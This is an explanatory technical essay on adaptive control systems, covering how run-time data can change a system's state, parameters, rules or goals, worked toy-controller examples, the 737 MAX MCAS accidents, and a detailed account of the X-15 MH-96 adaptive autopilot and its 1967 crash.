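# How running systems change their own behaviour: adaptive autopilots, self-driving cars and self-modifying software

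## What changes when a running system takes in new information

An adaptive system is a machine or program that changes its own behaviour during use in response to incoming data. Engineers began building such systems in the 1950s, mostly for aircraft. An aeroplane responds to its controls quite differently when flying low and slowly than when flying high and near the speed of sound, and designers wanted autopilots that would adjust to the difference. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the motivation for adaptive control to that problem. Engineers have since applied the idea to insulin pumps, cars, cloud services and, most recently, agents, which are language models that act in repeated steps through tools such as a file editor. A few of these agents rewrite their own code.

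Almost any machine with a sensor takes in new information at run time, that is, while it is operating rather than being designed, trained or tested. A thermostat that switches the heating on at 18 degrees, an autopilot that retunes itself in a dive and a program that replaces its own source code all respond to data, but certifying each one would be a very different job. Knowing that a machine responds to data therefore tells an engineer very little about how to check it. It helps to ask what the data change inside the system.

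### Four places where a change can land

When an ordinary autopilot is holding an aircraft at 10,000 feet and the altimeter reading drops to 9,950 feet, the autopilot raises the nose and the aircraft climbs back. The new reading changes only the autopilot's *state estimate*, its current picture of the aircraft and its surroundings, by updating the stored altitude from 10,000 to 9,950 feet. The same readings tomorrow will produce the same commands.

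Data can also change a *parameter*, a number in a rule. Changing it alters how the rule responds but not the rule's form. Suppose the autopilot raises the nose by one degree for every 100 feet the aircraft is below its target altitude. If the software detects that the aircraft keeps overshooting and reduces the one degree to half a degree, the same altimeter reading leads to a gentler command than before.

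The rule itself may also change, whether in its code, its structure or, in newer systems, the written instructions that a language model follows. An autopilot that reacted only to altitude might gain a line of code that makes it react to turbulence too. For most of the history of computing, people made such changes while the system was not running and had time to test the result.

New information can also change the goal or score, the measure by which the system (or the procedure that trains it) ranks one outcome above another. When a pilot dials in 12,000 feet instead of 10,000, the target altitude changes, but the autopilot still works to keep the altitude error small. If "keep the altitude error small" is replaced with "burn as little fuel as possible", the same accurate picture and well-tuned numbers serve a different goal. This kind of change is easy to miss because every internal measure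 of performance can be improving while the aircraft drifts away from its altitude. In a system that learns from ratings or clicks, the score can shift without anyone editing it if different people start doing the rating.

### A fixed rule with a wrong picture: MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much harm a wrong state estimate alone can do. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that trimmed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, passed a threshold. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian inquiry into Lion Air flight 610, MCAS used the angle-of-attack sensor on only one side of the aircraft on each flight. If the reading stayed high, MCAS trimmed the nose down again five seconds after the pilots had trimmed against it. On flight 610 the two sensors differed by about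 21 degrees, and MCAS activated more than twenty times in just over six minutes. The crash killed 181 passengers and eight crew (World of Aviation, 2019).

Less than five months later, on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the left sensor's reading reached 74.5 degrees while the right sensor's never passed 15.3. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) lists four automatic nose-down commands before the crash, which killed all 157 people on board. The French investigation bureau, BEA (2023), accepted the Ethiopian report's finding on MCAS but disputed its treatment of the crew's performance.

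MCAS learned nothing on either flight. Its thresholds and its code were the same at the end as at take-off.

### Feedback, gain and the gain table

*Feedback* means measuring what a process is doing, comparing the measurement with a target, and using the difference to determine the next command. The *gain* is the parameter that sets how strongly the controller reacts to that difference.

A process with a single unknown is enough to show what gain does, and later what learning does. A command u produces an output y:

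y = b·u

Here u might be the deflection of a control surface on the tail and y the rate at which the nose rises, so b measures how effective the surface is. The true b is 2 and the target y is 10, so the right command is u = 5, but the controller does not have the value of b.

The simplest controller never tries to find it out. At each step it adds a fixed fraction of the error to the previous command:

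new u = u + g·(10 − y)

With the gain g at 0.25 and a start from u = 0, the first four outputs are 0, 5, 7.5 and 8.75, so each step halves the remaining distance to 10. If b were 1 instead of 2, the output would approach 10 more slowly, with each step removing a quarter of the distance. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − g·b, so with this gain the controller converges to 10 for any b between 0 and 8, without storing an estimate of b.

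Feedback was originally introduced partly to cope with that sort of uncertainty. Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Control*, recalls that Harold Black invented the feedback amplifier to make circuits less sensitive to variation in their electronic tubes. Åström then calculates when a constant gain stops being enough. In one of his cases, the delay between command and response may lie anywhere between Tmin and Tmax. If the designer tolerates 20 degrees of variation in the phase margin, which is the loop's reserve against oscillation, the loop's crossover frequency must stay below 0.35/(Tmax − Tmin) radians per second. The crossover frequency is roughly the frequency of the fastest disturbance the loop can correct, so if the delay is uncertain by one second, the loop can't correct anything that cycles faster than about once in 18 seconds.

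A harder case is an integrator, a process whose output accumulates its input, when the direction of its response is unknown. The toy loop fails in the same way. With b = −2 and g still at 0.25, the error grows from 10 to 15 to 22.5, because every correction drives the output further from the target. Reversing the sign of g would fix this but make the controller fail for b = +2, so no constant g works for both.

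In most practical cases the trouble is milder, because engineers understand why b varies, but it still varies too widely for one gain. *Gain Scheduling*, a set of lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström, shows a flow loop whose valve responds unevenly over its range, so a fixed gain leaves the loop "either too slow or unstable". The toy process behaves the same way. With g at 0.25, halving an error takes about 27 steps when b is 0.1, and errors grow when b is 10. The slides compensate for the valve's uneven response by putting a rough approximation of its inverse curve ahead of it. The same controller then works at flows near 0.2, 1 and 5.

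In gain scheduling, engineers work out suitable controller settings in advance for each operating condition and store them in a table or a formula. The controller then looks up the right settings as conditions change. For an airliner, the lookup variables include airspeed, Mach number, mass and centre of gravity, according to *Adaptive LFT control of a civil aircraft*.

The gains of such an aircraft change throughout a flight, but the table they come from stays as the engineers loaded it, even after ten thousand flights, so the aircraft isn't learning. *Gain Scheduling*, a textbook chapter that shares its title with the slides, stresses that the method cannot correct an inaccurate entry during operation. If ice halves b while the airspeed stays the same, the controller looks up the same entry as before and gets half the response. *Adaptive LFT control of a civil aircraft* lists icing among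 the situations in which a schedule is expected to perform poorly, along with actuator faults and the loss of a lookup variable such as airspeed.

Åström also describes an auto-tuner, which falls between a fixed table and continuous learning. It temporarily replaces the normal controller with a relay, a switch that pushes the process with fixed strength d in one direction or the other depending on the sign of the error. This makes the process oscillate. If the oscillation has amplitude a, the process gain at that frequency is approximately πa/(4d), and the tuner computes new controller settings from this gain and the oscillation's period. The normal controller then resumes with those settings held constant. In one version, the tuner also stores the settings in a table with the operating condition they apply to, so the table fills up during service, but an operator decides when each tuning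 takes place.

### Numbers learned in service

*Adaptive Control*, a textbook by Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011), defines the field as the automatic adjustment of control parameters in real time, for processes whose characteristics are unknown or drift over time. Åström describes an inner loop, in which an ordinary controller steers the process, and an outer loop, which estimates the process's characteristics from its response and recomputes the controller's settings without an operator.

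The toy process needs very little to become adaptive. Drop the fixed gain g, give the controller an estimate of b, and let it command u = 10/estimate. Each step then produces evidence, since the output divided by the command is what b appears to be. The estimate moves by some multiple s of the gap:

new estimate = estimate + s·(y/u − estimate)

Åström would call this an indirect scheme, because the controller's setting comes by way of an explicit model of the process. (A direct scheme would adjust the multiplier 1/estimate itself.) Starting from an estimate of 1, two choices of s give these runs:

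| Step | Estimate, s = 0.5 | Output | Estimate, s = 2.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 11.4 | −0.25 | −80 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 10.7 | 5.375 | 3.7 |

With s = 0.5, the estimate moves halfway to the true value at each step, and the output settles towards 10. With s = 2.5, the estimate overshoots the true value by more than its previous error. At the third step it has the wrong sign, so the controller commands −40 instead of 5 and the output swings to −80. The two runs differ only in s; the code is identical, the sensor was accurate and b was 2 throughout.

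Each update multiplies the estimate's error by 1 − s, so the error shrinks when s is between 0 and 2 and grows when s is above 2. Without measurement noise, s = 1 would reach the right answer in a single step, but with real measurements it copies all the noise of the latest one into the estimate. If the errors in y/u are independent and of constant size, the estimate ends up with s/(2 − s) times their variance, which is all of it at s = 1, a third at 0.5, and about a nineteenth at 0.1. However, at s = 0.1 the estimate takes six or seven steps to close half of any gap. A designer therefore has to balance speed against steadiness before knowing how fast the real process will change.

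The update is gradient descent, familiar from machine learning, on the squared gap between the estimate and the evidence, with s as the step size. *Regret Analysis* (2025), a paper on the common ground between control engineering and machine learning, notes that control engineers knew gradient descent as the "MIT rule", and lists other techniques the fields share, including adaptive step sizes and early stopping. A badly chosen update is dangerous in both fields. Early self-adjusting controllers, such as the gain changer of the X-15 rocket plane, relied on rules of thumb. The aircraft crashed in 1967, and several decades of work on robustness followed.

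A good choice of s does not help if the measurements are wrong. Suppose the controller has found the right estimate, 2, and the sensor then starts to read double, showing 20 when the true output is 10. A controller with a fixed estimate would keep the true output at 10, and someone might ask why the screen showed 20. The adaptive controller with s = 0.5 raises its estimate to 3, then 3.5, then 3.75, and finally 4. The readings fall from 20 to 13.3, then 11.4, and eventually 10, just as they did in the healthy run in the table. When they settle, the sensor shows 10 but the true output is 5.

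A better formula could not have found the right answer from these data, because a process with b = 4 and a good sensor produces the same commands and readings as a process with b = 2 and a sensor that reads double. Telling them apart requires outside information, such as a second sensor or a limit on how large b can plausibly be. The fixed-gain controller would also drive the reading to 10 and the true output to 5. But the adaptive controller also produces an estimate of b, here 4, and an engineer who logged it and compared it with the design value of 2 would see that either the process or the sensor had changed.

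The data may also contain no information about b. If the target is 0, the command and output are also 0, and every possible b fits equally well. An aircraft in smooth level flight comes close to this because its controls barely move. Åström mentions the usual remedy, which is to add small deliberate disturbances to the command so that the output shows how the process responds. These also disturb the output that the controller is meant to hold steady. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the balance between learning about a process and controlling it as a huge challenge and the grand goal of the field.

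### Where a parameter becomes a program

The four categories are useful, but they overlap. A designer can treat an unknown parameter as one more component of the state and estimate it with much the same mathematics. Landau and colleagues devote a section to how recursive least squares, a standard way to learn parameters, relates to the Kalman filter, the standard way to estimate a state. In practice, parameters and states differ in how long the number persists and how much later behaviour depends on it.

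A system that changes only its numbers can still acquire a new rule, because a number can select or spell out a rule. Suppose the toy controller had one extra parameter, where 0 means "divide 10 by the estimate" and 1 means "multiply 10 by the estimate". Changing that parameter from 0 to 1 would make the controller follow a different law without altering any code. The parameter could also be a long list of numbers, each standing for an operation, with a fixed piece of software that reads the list and carries out the operations in order. Such software is an interpreter, and the list is a program. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single fixed machine can carry out any computation if it receives a suitable description of it as input. Ordinary computers depend on this, and store their instructions in memory as numbers, just as they store data.

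Conversely, a self-rewriting program can be described as a fixed one by treating the interpreter, which never changes, as the program and everything else as data. Whether a system modifies its code or only its parameters therefore depends partly on where the person describing it draws the boundary between program and data. If a rule restricted only code changes, a developer could easily comply by relabelling the code as data, without changing how the system works.

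Changing a neural network's weights is somewhere between adjusting a gain and rewriting a program. Training changes the values of these parameters, of which there are often millions or billions, but not the arithmetic that combines them. Suppose an artificial neuron adds two inputs, each 1 when a fault alarm is sounding and 0 when it isn't, and orders a shutdown if the sum exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 1.5, it orders a shutdown only when both alarms sound. A small adjustment, lowering the threshold to 0.5, makes it do so when either sounds, which most people would call a change of rule. A large network contains many such neurons, and nobody can tell from a list of altered weights which rules have changed.

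Developers normally release language models with frozen weights. Training sets the weights, the developer tests the model, and every conversation then uses the same weights until the developer ships another version. What a user types changes the model's context, the text it is currently processing. The context corresponds loosely to the state estimate in the autopilot example, but it may also contain instructions, and a model that follows them acts much like an interpreter that has received a program as data. Freezing the weights prevents a released model's behaviour from changing through weight updates, but text can still change it, including any notes or instructions that an agent can store and read back later.

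### What an update can reach

The safety of an update depends less on what the change is called than on which behaviours it can reach and whether some bound holds over all of them. A controller with one adjustable number can be more dangerous than a program that rewrites itself, if the number can cross zero and the program can choose only among three versions that people have already tested. Landau and colleagues discuss a method similar to that program's, multiple-model control with switching, in which the system picks from a prepared set of models and controllers. If the set is small, engineers can examine each member, but they also have to examine the switching, because rapid alternation between two stable controllers can make the system unstable.

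When the parameter varies continuously, the usual safeguard is to limit its range. Landau and colleagues cover this technique, called projection, in their chapter on robust estimation. In the toy case, suppose engineers know that b lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and the software moves any estimate outside that range to the nearest limit. The excessive step size of 2.5 now makes the estimate alternate between 1.5 and 2.5, and the output between 13.3 and 8. This is poor control, but the command never reverses. The sensor that reads double also does less harm. The estimate stops at 2.5, the true output is 8 instead of 5, and the sensor shows 16 against a target of 10, so the discrepancy remains visible.

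The bound makes control worse when the process leaves the expected range. If damage cuts b to 1, the estimate sticks at 1.5 and the output at 6.7, though an unbounded learner with s = 0.5 would have recovered. If b turns negative, a bound that keeps the estimate positive guarantees that the controller pushes in the wrong direction. Removing the bound can also fail. With s = 0.5, an estimate moving from 2 to −2 lands on zero after one step, and the controller has to divide by the estimate. The designer must therefore decide in advance which unexpected changes the system should be able to adapt to, and accept that it will handle the others badly.

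Limiting the size of each change does not limit the total change. If each update can move an estimate by at most 0.1, twenty-one updates in the same direction can still take it from 2 to below zero. MCAS had this defect, although it was not an adaptive system. FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator's account of its review, explains that each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by an amount that did not depend on its current position, so repeated commands could move it further than the crew could counter with the elevator. Boeing's revised software compares readings from both sensors and allows only one activation per high-angle event. It also stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the aircraft's pitch. This last change is an *authority limit*, a fixed bound on how far an automatic function may move the system's output in total, however many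 commands it issues.

The same review illustrates how much work it takes for people to check a change to a rule. The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on review, certification testing and evaluation of documents before the aircraft returned to service. Nobody can repeat that for every value of an estimate that changes many times a second. People can instead examine the whole set of values the estimate might take beforehand, but only if the set is small or regular enough to analyse. For the toy controller, the set is an interval, and checking the two ends is enough. For a neural network, it is a space with millions of dimensions, about which engineers can usually establish much less. For a system free to write any program, a general check is impossible in principle, because no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour (Rice's theorem,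 1953).

An authority limit avoids the need for that analysis because it constrains what the system can output, regardless of how the system produced it. In the toy process, holding u between 4 and 6.7 keeps the true output between 8 and 13.3 as long as b is 2, whether the command came from a fixed rule, a learned estimate, a neural network or a program written a minute ago. This works only if the adaptive part cannot edit the limit and the output is simple enough to limit. A stabiliser angle is easy to confine to a range, but the text and computer commands that an agent produces are much harder.

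## The X-15's self-adjusting autopilot and the crash of 1967

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, its engine carried it to the edge of space, and it glided to a landing in California roughly 12 minutes later. Two of the programme's three aircraft had simple stabilising systems whose gains stayed where the pilot set them. The third, the X-15-3, had the MH-96, a Honeywell system that adjusted its own gains in flight. The X-15-3 broke up on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Later analyses differ on how much the adaptation contributed to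 the crash.

### From thin air to thick

An aeroplane's tail turns it by pushing on the air, so the effect of one degree of tail movement grows with dynamic pressure, which is half the air's density times the square of the speed. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the X-15-3 flew at dynamic pressures from almost zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot. In the toy process y = b·u, b would climb from near zero to its maximum within a couple of minutes of descent. No single gain is ideal over that range, and one that is safe in thick air leaves the aircraft poorly damped at the start of re-entry. At the top of the flight, where the tail had no effect, small rockets called reaction controls turned the aircraft.

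Most supersonic aircraft of the time used a gain table. The Air Force wanted a different system for its planned space glider, the Dyna-Soar, and chose the X-15 to test it. Gregory explains in *Self-Adaptive Flight-Control Studies Applicable to Dyna-Soar* that filling in a table takes detailed knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics at every flight condition, but the glider would have to fly properly the first time, pass through regions with no usable air data for the lookup, and cope with structural changes as it heated up.

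### How the MH-96 set its gain

The pilot's stick moved the tail through an ordinary mechanical linkage. It also sent the MH-96 an electrical signal that set a target rate of rotation. A small circuit smoothed this target into the response the designers wanted. In pitch it had a time constant of half a second, which means that the target reached about 63% of its final value in that time. The MH-96 then subtracted the rate that a gyroscope measured, multiplied the difference by the gain K, and moved the tail by the result. Ignoring all delays, with r as the target rate and q as the actual rate, this gives

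q = b·K·(r − q), so q = r·bK/(1 + bK)

If bK is 1, the aircraft reaches half the target rate, and halving b cuts that to a third of the target. If bK is 20, it reaches 95% of the target, and halving b only cuts that to 91%. So with a high enough gain, the aircraft responds in nearly the same way whatever b is.

The delays are what stop engineers from simply choosing an enormous K. The servo and the tail take time to move, so each correction arrives late, and above some *critical gain* the late corrections add to the error instead of removing it. The critical gain falls as b rises. Honeywell's idea was to keep K just below it at all times, without measuring b. Gregory and NASA describe the loop that did this:

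1. While the servo is quiet, a constant bias slowly drives the gain up.
2. At the critical gain, the servo starts a small, steady oscillation, which engineers call a *limit cycle*.
3. A band-pass filter, which lets through only a narrow range of frequencies, picks this oscillation out of the servo signal.
4. A rectifier converts it to a voltage proportional to its amplitude.
5. The gain changer compares the voltage with a fixed set point. Motors raise the gain if the oscillation is too small and lower it if the oscillation is too large, and the process repeats.

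K changes at a rate proportional to A₀ − A, where A is the measured amplitude and A₀ is the set point.

The scheme depends on knowing the frequency of the oscillation in advance. NASA says it lies between the aircraft's natural frequency and the lowest frequency at which the structure vibrates, but gives no figure for the X-15. Gregory gives 4 cycles per second for a similar Honeywell system on an F-101 fighter. That oscillation was about as small as the background noise, and the pilots could not feel it.

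This design changes only the gain, within fixed limits. But the MH-96 had no estimate of b that anyone could inspect. It used the amplitude at one frequency as a proxy for how close the aircraft was to instability. If something else shakes the servo at that frequency, the gain falls even though the aircraft is stable, and if something hides the oscillation, the gain climbs past the critical value.

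### What 65 flights showed

Problems appeared as soon as engineers connected the hardware to a full-size working mock-up of the X-15's controls. The mechanical linkage had far more slack than the F-101's. The slack absorbed small servo movements, so no oscillation built up and the gain drifted above its critical value. The first disturbance large enough to take up the slack then made the pilot's controls shake. The engineers slowed the servos to roughly the tail's maximum speed, 26 degrees per second, and made the gain drop faster once shaking began.

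A structural problem emerged very late in development. On an X-15 with the older, low-gain system, feedback had made the tail vibrate at its structural frequency, and the MH-96 had much higher gains. Honeywell added a deep notch filter, which removes signals in a narrow frequency band. A notch filter also delays signals at neighbouring frequencies, and this delay produced its own limit cycles. The engineers compromised by letting more of the structural frequency through and lowering the whole gain range.

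The MH-96 first flew in December 1961 and made 65 flights, the highest to 354,200 feet. NASA concluded that it gave a nearly constant response at essentially all flight conditions where the tail had any effect, and that its designers had not needed accurate aerodynamic data. In the simulator it gave acceptable handling even when engineers altered the aerodynamics so much that the aircraft could not be flown unaided.

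In flight, the benefit was narrower. Pilots rated the MH-96 about the same as the fixed-gain system except where dynamic pressure was low. It did best during re-entry, when its higher gain damped out oscillations before the aircraft reached denser air. Elsewhere, the MH-96 held the damping ratio, a measure of how quickly oscillations die away, at 0.5. With the fixed-gain system the ratio varied but never fell below 0.3, and pilots could not tell the difference.

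The autopilot also compensated for faults. If one of its two electronic channels failed, the other raised its gain. Maintenance technicians found eight component failures that had not affected performance in flight. This is good for reliability but removes a warning that something has failed. Thompson and Welsh make a similar complaint in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, where they say the aircraft felt completely solid to the pilot right up to the point of losing control. They attribute this to the system holding a commanded rate, not to its changing gains.

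NASA's first main criticism was that the gain fell at the wrong times. Turbulence, electrical noise and sharp stick movements contain some energy at the frequency that the filter passes, so the gain changer lowered the gain as it would for a limit cycle. The gain was away from its critical value most of the time, but this usually did no harm because even the minimum gain gave acceptable handling.

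Its second, more serious criticism was that on two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the gain was too high. NASA published the record of one of these flights, in which the pitch gain was at its maximum, far above critical, when the pilot made a modest pitch command and some roll command at the same time. The mechanical linkage let a pilot demand more than the electronics could handle. When that happened, the electrical signal stuck at its limit and carried no small ripple for the filter to detect. The gain therefore stayed too high and the servo loop became unstable.

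The oscillation grew until the servo was moving as fast as it could. A tail surface limited to 26 degrees per second can follow a smooth oscillation of 4 cycles per second only up to about one degree either side of centre. If the command is larger, the surface moves at constant speed, traces a sawtooth and falls further behind. This added delay makes the instability worse. Because the X-15 used the same two tail surfaces for pitch and roll, a tail already moving at full speed in pitch could not move any faster to control roll.

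### Flight 3-65

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the last flight of the X-15-3 to the second. Adams dropped from the B-52 at 10:30:07. At 10:31:07, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip pod began to arc, and electrical noise spread through the aircraft until 10:33:53. NASA did not consider such equipment critical to the flight, so it had not required environmental tests.

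The noise kept driving the gains down. Thompson and Welsh point out that this would hardly have mattered at lower altitudes. But the MH-96 also used its average gain to switch the reaction rockets, since a high gain normally meant thin air. It armed the rockets when the gain reached 90% and disarmed them when the gain fell to 60%. Because the noise held the gain down, the rockets stayed off for nearly all of the flight above the atmosphere, and nothing in the cockpit showed Adams that they were off.

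By 10:31:28 Adams had reported that the computer and instrument malfunction lights were on. Soon afterwards he rocked the wings for an experiment and banked further than planned, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. At 10:32:28 he reported losing the pitch and roll dampers, which he re-engaged within about five seconds. Shortly after passing the top of the climb, at about 261,000 feet, he changed to a second stick that fired the rockets directly. His attitude indicator was in a special mode for precise tracking, and Barshi and colleagues find that his corrections made sense only if he was reading it as if it were in its normal mode. The drift grew, but at 10:33:25 ground control was still telling him he was in "real good shape". By 240,000 feet the aircraft was flying sideways, and at 10:34:01 Adams radioed that he was in a spin.

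All the gains now rose to maximum, because the aircraft's fast rotation and Adams's large commands masked the small oscillation that would normally have held them down. A circuit for detecting broken gyroscopes also switched off the yaw damper, because the yaw rate had passed 20 degrees per second. At 10:34:30, after three turns, the spin stopped at about 120,000 feet and left the aircraft upside down in a 45-degree dive.

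The pitch gain should have fallen as the air thickened, but at 10:34:37 the tail began to swing back and forth through an arc of 20 degrees at its maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. Thompson and Welsh report that this instability kept the gain changer from lowering the gain. Adams no longer had effective control in pitch or roll. The aircraft started to break up at 10:34:54, 17 seconds after the oscillation began. In less than four minutes, both weaknesses that NASA would list in 1971 had appeared, first a gain that was too low and then one that was too high.

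At 26 degrees per second, the tail needs about 1.5 seconds to travel 20 degrees and back, so the final oscillation had a frequency of roughly two-thirds of a cycle per second. If the filter on the X-15 was tuned anywhere near the F-101's 4 cycles per second, most of this motion was far below its band. The gain changer would then have registered very little of it, even though the oscillation was moving the whole tail.

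Adams could have lowered the gain by hand. Thompson and Welsh suggest several possible reasons he did not, including the lack of any warning, the violent motion and the acceleration forces. Barshi and colleagues think he would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he changed sticks, as he was supposed to.

### Why saturation is dangerous for adaptive controllers

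An actuator *saturates* when it reaches the limit of its travel or speed. Saturation is a problem for any controller, but it is worse for an adaptive one because it distorts the measurements the controller uses to adapt. On the X-15 it hid the oscillation. In a controller that estimates b, it makes a healthy process seem to respond weakly.

Suppose the toy learner has s = 0.5, a true b of 2 and a correct estimate, but its actuator cannot deliver more than 4. When the controller commands 5, the output is 8 instead of 10. The learner divides 8 by the commanded 5 and gets 1.6 for b, so its estimate falls to 1.8 and the next command rises to 5.6. The actuator still delivers only 4, so each further step cuts the estimate by another tenth. After ten steps in all, the estimate is about 0.7 and the command is 14.3. If the limit then disappears, the output jumps to nearly 29.

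A simple fix in this example is to divide by the 4 that the actuator delivered instead of the 5 that the controller commanded, which keeps the estimate at 2. Doing the same on an aircraft requires a sensor on the actuator or a good model of its limits. A limit on speed is harder to model than a limit on travel, because what the actuator can deliver depends on where it was a moment earlier.

### Two accounts of the oscillation

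Thompson and Welsh, writing at NASA soon after the crash, blamed both the control hardware and the autopilot's adaptive feature. They thought that faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented this particular failure, and that an electric stick with no mechanical linkage might have done so too. But they held that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because in theory it should have worked despite such compromises in the hardware.

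In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. They modelled the X-15 and the MH-96 on a computer and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, starting 80 seconds into the run. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, then went into a spinning dive, and the gain system showed a limit cycle.

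They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller that starts from a conventional gain table, covering ten points along the planned path, and adds an adaptive correction with an upper bound. The controller also calculates how much of the tracking error comes from the tail reaching its limit of travel, and adapts only to the rest. This is a more elaborate version of the repair to the toy learner. With the same 80% loss, the simulated aircraft completed its flight. The same team developed the argument further in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010).

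That is good evidence that the newer controller copes with a severely weakened tail surface and that the reconstructed MH-96 does not. It is much weaker evidence about flight 3-65. Dydek and colleagues believed that no recorded data from the crash were available and worked from the radio transcript, although Thompson and Welsh had published traces of the tail servo and the pitch gain in 1970. Those traces show gains falling repeatedly during a temporary disturbance, which kept the reaction rockets off. They do not suggest that one surface lost most of its effect for the rest of the flight. The 2008 model also has no reaction rockets. Its only controls are the engine, the two tail surfaces and the rudder.

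The simulation also never recovered from the spin, whereas the real oscillation began seven seconds after Adams recovered. *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007), the thesis that describes the model in detail, gives further reasons for caution. The model treats the aircraft as perfectly rigid, so it leaves out the notch filter. It limits how far the tail can move but not how fast. Its band-pass filter is centred on 0.5 cycles per second, which is an eighth of the F-101 figure and close to the frequency of the oscillation that destroyed the real aircraft. Its gain changer therefore measures something different from what Gregory described.

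Even so, Dydek and colleagues conclude that with a modern controller all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe, "without a single exception". Their evidence covers only one type of failure on one planned path, which can't support that conclusion. The proof behind the design, in Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky's *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, requires commands that change slowly enough, which is doubtful for an aircraft coming out of a spin. Dydek's thesis also reports that a guarantee covering any partial loss of effectiveness holds for a simplified linear model of the aircraft but fails in the full simulation.

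Orr, Statler and Barshi had better data for the NASA reassessment, *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (2014). They combined reconstructed flight data with a simulation of the control system, and also used the accident board's report and Honeywell's design reports. They report new conclusions about why the control system misbehaved, and attribute the accident to interactions between the aircraft's systems and to oversights in the design of the pilot's interface.

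One possible explanation for the oscillation, pieced together from NASA's 1971 account, is that the notch filter and the tail's speed limit acted together. The filter delayed the signal by as much as the engineers thought the control loop could tolerate. Once the tail was moving at its maximum speed, it added a further delay, which grew with the size of the command. Together, the two delays could keep an oscillation going at a gain that would have been safe for small movements. This explanation does not depend on the gain changing, so a fixed gain of the same size would have been just as dangerous.

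But the gain changer had set the gain that high. The fixed-gain system on the other two aircraft ran at much lower values. Barshi and colleagues, including Orr, count the design of the adaptive gain control and the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as contributing factors. They reserve the word "causal" for the untested experiment and for the failure of both the aircraft's systems and ground control to warn Adams. They also attribute the break-up to oscillations that the MH-96 induced, so their conclusion is close to Thompson and Welsh's.

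To test whether the crash depended on the gain changer, one could run Orr's simulation from the end of the spin with the same commands, but hold the gain at the proper value for the dynamic pressure at each moment. If the tail still oscillates, the filters and the rate limit are enough to explain the crash. If it doesn't, the crash required the gain changer's failure to lower the gain. Thompson and Welsh mention simulator studies after the crash that appear to have pointed to a lower gain as the remedy, which favours the second explanation, though they give little detail.

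Neither group is a complete outsider. Boeing funded the 2008 study and employed one of its three authors, all of whom were developing adaptive controllers. Orr has also worked on adaptive control for launch vehicles, in a project with a NASA colleague that Orr and VanZwieten describe. Designers of new adaptive systems benefit if the fault lay in an outdated method or outside the adaptation altogether. This is a reason to look closely at what each model leaves out, but not to dismiss either result.

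The accident board's recommendations dealt mostly with people and displays. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, it asked for a heading indicator in the control room and for medical screening of future X-15 pilots for vertigo. Thompson and Welsh advised designers to show that an adaptive system had distinct advantages over a well-designed simpler one before choosing it. They pointed out that the fixed-gain X-15s had handled satisfactorily beyond Mach 6, and that if one gain was not enough, a designer could switch between several fixed levels.

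## Neural networks that learn in flight

When NASA flew a neural network in an F-15's control system in 2006, engineers had proofs that certain learning rules keep an aircraft stable. They had no such proofs in the X-15's day. The proofs rest on assumptions that real aircraft only partly meet, and many of the problems in later flight tests can be traced to those assumptions.

### A model to copy and a quantity that never grows

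Model-reference adaptive control uses a *reference model*, a small onboard calculation of how the aircraft should respond to the pilot's stick. The difference between the aircraft's actual response and the model's is the tracking error. An *update law* adjusts the controller's parameters based on this error.

Roll is the simplest case. Let p be the roll rate and p′ the rate at which it changes, and suppose

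p′ = a·p + u

Here u is the roll acceleration that the controls supply and a is an unknown constant. On a healthy aircraft a is negative, because the air resists a rolling wing. The designers choose a reference model with roll rate m:

m′ = −2m + 2r

where r is the roll rate that the pilot asks for. The controller commands u = 2r − θ·p, with θ adjustable. If θ equals a + 2, the aircraft behaves exactly like the model. Call that ideal value θ*. Nobody knows it, because nobody knows a, so the controller starts from a guess and changes it according to the tracking error e = p − m:

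θ′ = γ·e·p

The constant γ is the learning rate. If the aircraft rolls right faster than the model, e and p are both positive, so θ rises and the controller resists the roll more strongly.

To prove that this works, engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that measures how far the system is from where it should be and that never grows. Here it is

V = ½e² + (θ − θ*)²/(2γ)

The equations above give e′ = −2e − (θ − θ*)·p. The designers chose the update law so that the terms containing the unknown θ* cancel in V′, which leaves V′ = −2e². Since V′ is never positive, V cannot exceed its starting value, so e and θ stay bounded. Proving that e tends to zero takes a further step.

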